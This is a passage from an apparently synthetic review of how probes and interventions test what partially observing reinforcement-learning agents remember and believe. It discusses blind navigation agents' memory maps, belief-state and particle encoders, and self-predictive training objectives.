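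The same networks explained 41 percent of the variance before training, compared with 67 percent after. Random connections can retain traces of past inputs for a while, and a probe can learn to decode them. With suitably scaled random connections, networks in which only the final weighted sum was trained estimated value nearly as well as fully trained ones. A successful probe may therefore show only that a recurrent network retains some of its history. Attributing the result to training requires an untrained network as a control.

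Trained and untrained networks differed more clearly in how their activity changed over time. The belief returns to its resting value about 10 steps after a reward, but takes longer after an odour because the reward can arrive up to 14 steps later. This difference appeared in every trained network but not in the untrained ones.

The 25-number belief was also harder to read from networks with only two units, even though they learned to predict reward accurately. Like the critic that merges the two signs, these networks kept the information needed to estimate value and dropped much of the rest. A researcher who saw only the belief probe's result might have concluded that they had learned poorly.

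### Maps in the memory of blind agents

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing whether an agent uses what it remembers. Its blind agents move through 3D models of real houses towards a goal. At each step they receive only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, which a recurrent network combines with its memory. They reached the goal in 95 percent of episodes in houses they had never entered.

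A linear probe on the memory detected with 98 percent accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and ten of the network's 3,072 memory values were enough for 96 percent. The agents have no collision sensor, but they can infer a collision when they try to move forward and their position hardly changes, which requires remembering the previous position. Wijmans and colleagues compare the result with random guessing, which scores 50 percent. The same probe on the current observation would be a stricter comparison, because collisions may be more common at some positions relative to the goal.

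To find out how far back the useful memory reaches, Wijmans and colleagues limited the network to its last k observations. With k = 1 the agents almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving up to about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. This is an intervention on the whole memory, so it shows that the agents depend on it. A network trained with unlimited memory might fail with a short one simply because it is not used to it, so they also trained agents with limited memories. Even with 256 steps, the longest they could train, these agents performed worse than those with unlimited memory.

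They then trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, using only locations within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by dividing the area where the predicted and true free space overlap by the total area the two cover together. The average score was 32.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for an untrained network moved along the same path. Some of the detail comes from the decoder, which can learn what houses usually look like. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the decoder tended to add a parallel wall to make a corridor. The comparison with the untrained network helps account for this, because that network's decoder could learn the same regularities.

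Another experiment copied the first agent's final memory into a second agent, which Wijmans and colleagues had trained separately to navigate with such memories. Starting from the same place with the same goal, the second agent took shortcuts and avoided the first agent's detours. It scored 85 percent on path efficiency, a measure that also counts failures, compared with 63 percent for the first agent. The second agent also did better than the first when it started with an empty memory, so a fairer measure of the copied memory's effect is the 13 percentage points it added over that empty start.

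The transplant shows that the memory contains information about the house that another network can learn to use, but not that the first agent uses the same information, or that any agent uses the part of the memory from which the decoder produced its map. Testing this would require editing the memory to move a wall and checking whether the agent walks around the wall's new location.

The agents also forgot selectively, as a probe for past positions made larger errors for detours than for the rest of the route. Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of a readable map in agents with a depth camera, although these agents received strictly more information. The researchers suspect that an agent that can see obstacles has easier ways to solve the task and does not need a map.

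### Giving the agent an explicit belief

If an agent needs a belief, a designer can try to build one in. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) does this for RWKV, a recurrent design that trains about as efficiently as a transformer but keeps a memory of fixed size. The policy receives two sets of features, one meant to represent the agent's estimate and the other its uncertainty.

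In Xiao's test, a hidden label is +1 or −1, and each observation is the label plus random noise. The agent can wait for another observation, for a reward of −0.05, or guess the label, for a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The standard deviation of the noise is also hidden and varies between episodes, so the same observations can justify different degrees of confidence. If the observations add up to 1, the probability that the label is +1 is above 0.999 when the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.80 when it is 1.2.

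| Policy | Return, training noise | Return, stronger noise |
|---|---|---|
| current observation only | 0.909 ± 0.006 | 0.630 ± 0.008 |
| ordinary recurrent summary | 0.924 ± 0.008 | 0.643 ± 0.011 |
| estimate and uncertainty | 0.919 ± 0.013 | 0.650 ± 0.015 |

The differences between the two recurrent policies are smaller than the error ranges, and each policy had only three training runs, so it is unclear whether the explicit features help. Xiao also trained these features to match the true posterior, which the simulator can supply, but this lowered the return under stronger noise to 0.634. The term "belief state" here describes what the designer intends the features to be. Whether they track the agent's correct uncertainty has to be tested, which one could do in this task by comparing them with the exact posterior.

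*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) avoids that uncertainty about the belief by calculating it outside the network. The belief is a set of weighted particles, each a guess at the hidden state. An encoder turns the particles into a fixed list of features, and the policy acts on these features and whatever is directly visible. The experiments vary only the encoder, so they test which features of a given belief are useful for control.

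Some encoders learned from reward alone, while others were pretrained either to reconstruct the particles or to predict a variable chosen for the task. The results below are for the Set Transformer, an encoder that can compare particles with one another. When it was pretrained, its parameters stayed fixed while the policy learned. Each figure is an average over five training runs, each tested on 300 episodes.

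| Task | Reward only | Reconstruction first | Task variable first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon Sweep: reach all five radio beacons | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Faint Beacon: reach the one that transmits least | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Diffuse Beacon: reach the one with the most scattered signals | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Odd–Even: name a hidden whole number | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Lantern Ant Tag: find a target that is rarely visible | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

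(For Beacon Sweep the figure is the share of beacons reached, for the others the success rate.)

Reconstruction helped a great deal when the agent had to visit every beacon. When it had to choose one of the five, it succeeded less than 20 percent of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. Gupta and colleagues conclude that an encoding can allow accurate reconstruction of the belief without being a good input for control.

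One possible explanation is that the encoder loses the small differences in particle counts that the task depends on. The faintest beacon has between 6 and 15 of the 100 particles, and at least 5 fewer than any other. The reconstruction error measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the original set of particles into the reconstructed one, so an encoder that blurs a difference of 5 particles makes only a small error. Another possible explanation is that the features contain the difference in a form that the policy cannot easily learn to use. A probe for the faintest beacon could distinguish the two cases.

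The success of the task variable also needs qualifying. In the beacon tasks, the encoder learned to predict the direction and distance to the correct beacon, which is nearly the whole answer and requires labels from the simulator. In Lantern Ant Tag, where the variable was the target's position, predicting it did not help. With Deep Sets, a simpler encoder, success fell from 0.59 with reward alone to 0.30. An encoder that learns to output a single best guess may discard the uncertainty that tells the agent where to search.

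### What each training objective requires of the features

Most agents have no calculated belief to encode, so their features depend on what the network is trained to predict. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) compares features that only have to support the optimal action values with features that must also predict either the next features, which is called self-prediction, or the next observation.

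Adding a lamp to the junction task illustrates the difference. The lamp is red or green at random, keeps its colour in the corridor and at the junction, and is unrelated to the prize. The table shows what the features in the corridor must distinguish under each objective.

| Objective | Looked or waited | Side on the sign | Colour of the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| optimal action values | yes | no | no |
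| action values and self-prediction | yes | yes | no |
| action values and observation prediction | yes | yes | yes |

In the corridor, the best return is 1 after either sign, so the action values do not require separate features for the two signs. They do at the junction, where the best turn depends on the sign. A network that recomputes its features from the whole history at every step could use the same features for both signs in the corridor and still separate them at the junction. A recurrent network that did this would lose the sign from its memory, so it has to learn from rewards at the junction what to keep one step earlier.

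Self-prediction provides this training signal directly. If the corridor features are the same for both signs, they cannot be used to predict which features the agent will have at the junction. Observation prediction also trains the network to retain the lamp's colour, because the lamp will be visible at the next step. The sign will not be visible then, so predicting observations alone would not train the network to retain it, but learning the action values does.

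Ni and colleagues prove that features that predict rewards and observations, and that the network updates recurrently, are also self-predictive. Self-predictive features that predict rewards form an information state, so they determine the optimal action values. Neither result need hold in reverse. They show too that a network with correct action values and self-prediction needs no separate training on rewards, because the expected reward follows from the features z:

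r(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)]

However, the table gives only minimum requirements. A network trained only on values may still encode the lamp's colour, just as untrained networks retain traces of past inputs. We therefore can't tell from finding the colour with a probe which objective produced the features.

An agent trained to predict its own next features can do so perfectly by making all features constant, but constant features carry no information about the observations. Practitioners usually prevent this by treating the next features as a fixed target, so that training adjusts the prediction but does not pull the target towards it. Ni and colleagues prove that this prevents collapse for a linear encoder under idealised training. In simulated robot tasks with 50 features, the features lost many of their independent directions when training could also change the target,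 and far fewer when the target was fixed. Anyone interpreting the features should check for collapse first, because a probe cannot read a variable from directions the features have lost.

Ni and colleagues compared the objectives by the returns that the agents earned. On 20 MiniGrid tasks with rare rewards, with nine training runs per task, agents that also predicted observations did best on average, followed by agents with self-prediction and then agents trained on reward alone. Observations in these tasks are easier to predict because they are clean and the environments are deterministic. When the researchers added between 16 and 256 random numbers to the observations of simulated robots, agents that predicted observations deteriorated much faster than those with self-prediction.

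Agents trained on reward alone also did worst in that test, which surprised Ni and colleagues because these agents did not have to predict the random numbers. An objective that requires the features to encode little information does not necessarily teach the network to ignore other information. Reward may also be too weak a signal to teach the network quickly what matters.

A designer can also train the network to describe its situation in words. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* adds an output that predicts a short text with the agent's position, goal, current subgoal, recent progress and inventory. The simulator supplies most of the correct text during training, but the policy never receives it as input. The agents see only a 5 × 5 window of a 9 × 9 grid and earn a reward only if they finish the task. On the 15 medium-difficulty tasks, in which the agent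 must make an object before reaching or holding it, agents with this output always did better than ordinary PPO agents. Neither kind of agent solved the hardest tasks.

The paper also measured how easily probes could read several variables at 40 points during training, with ten training runs. The measure scores probes higher when they succeed with little data, so it reflects how accessible a variable is as well as whether it is present. Whether the target was visible and which subgoal the agent had reached became steadily easier to read in agents with the text output, but not in ordinary PPO agents. The target's visibility also did not become readable in agents that learned to describe only their goal and subgoal, and these agents performed poorly on the two medium tasks used to compare versions of the text.

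The design controls well for memory by applying the probes both to the features that the policy receives and to the encoding of the current observation before it is combined with memory. A variable that can be decoded only from the policy's features must have come from memory.

The text output works like a probe trained together with the agent. It can show what is readable from the features, but the policy has a separate output and need not use the same information. The paper therefore goes further than its evidence when it presents the text as a readable account of what the agent believes at each step. An agent trained on a single task can also name its goal from its parameters, without any evidence from the current episode. The training label for the progress word comes from the critic, not the simulator. It is "closer" when the critic's value estimate has just risen and "farther" when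 it has just fallen, so the word describes the agent's features, and an error in the critic becomes an error in the text. To test whether the policy uses what the text describes, one could edit the features until the text names a different object in the inventory, then check whether the agent acts as if it were holding that object.
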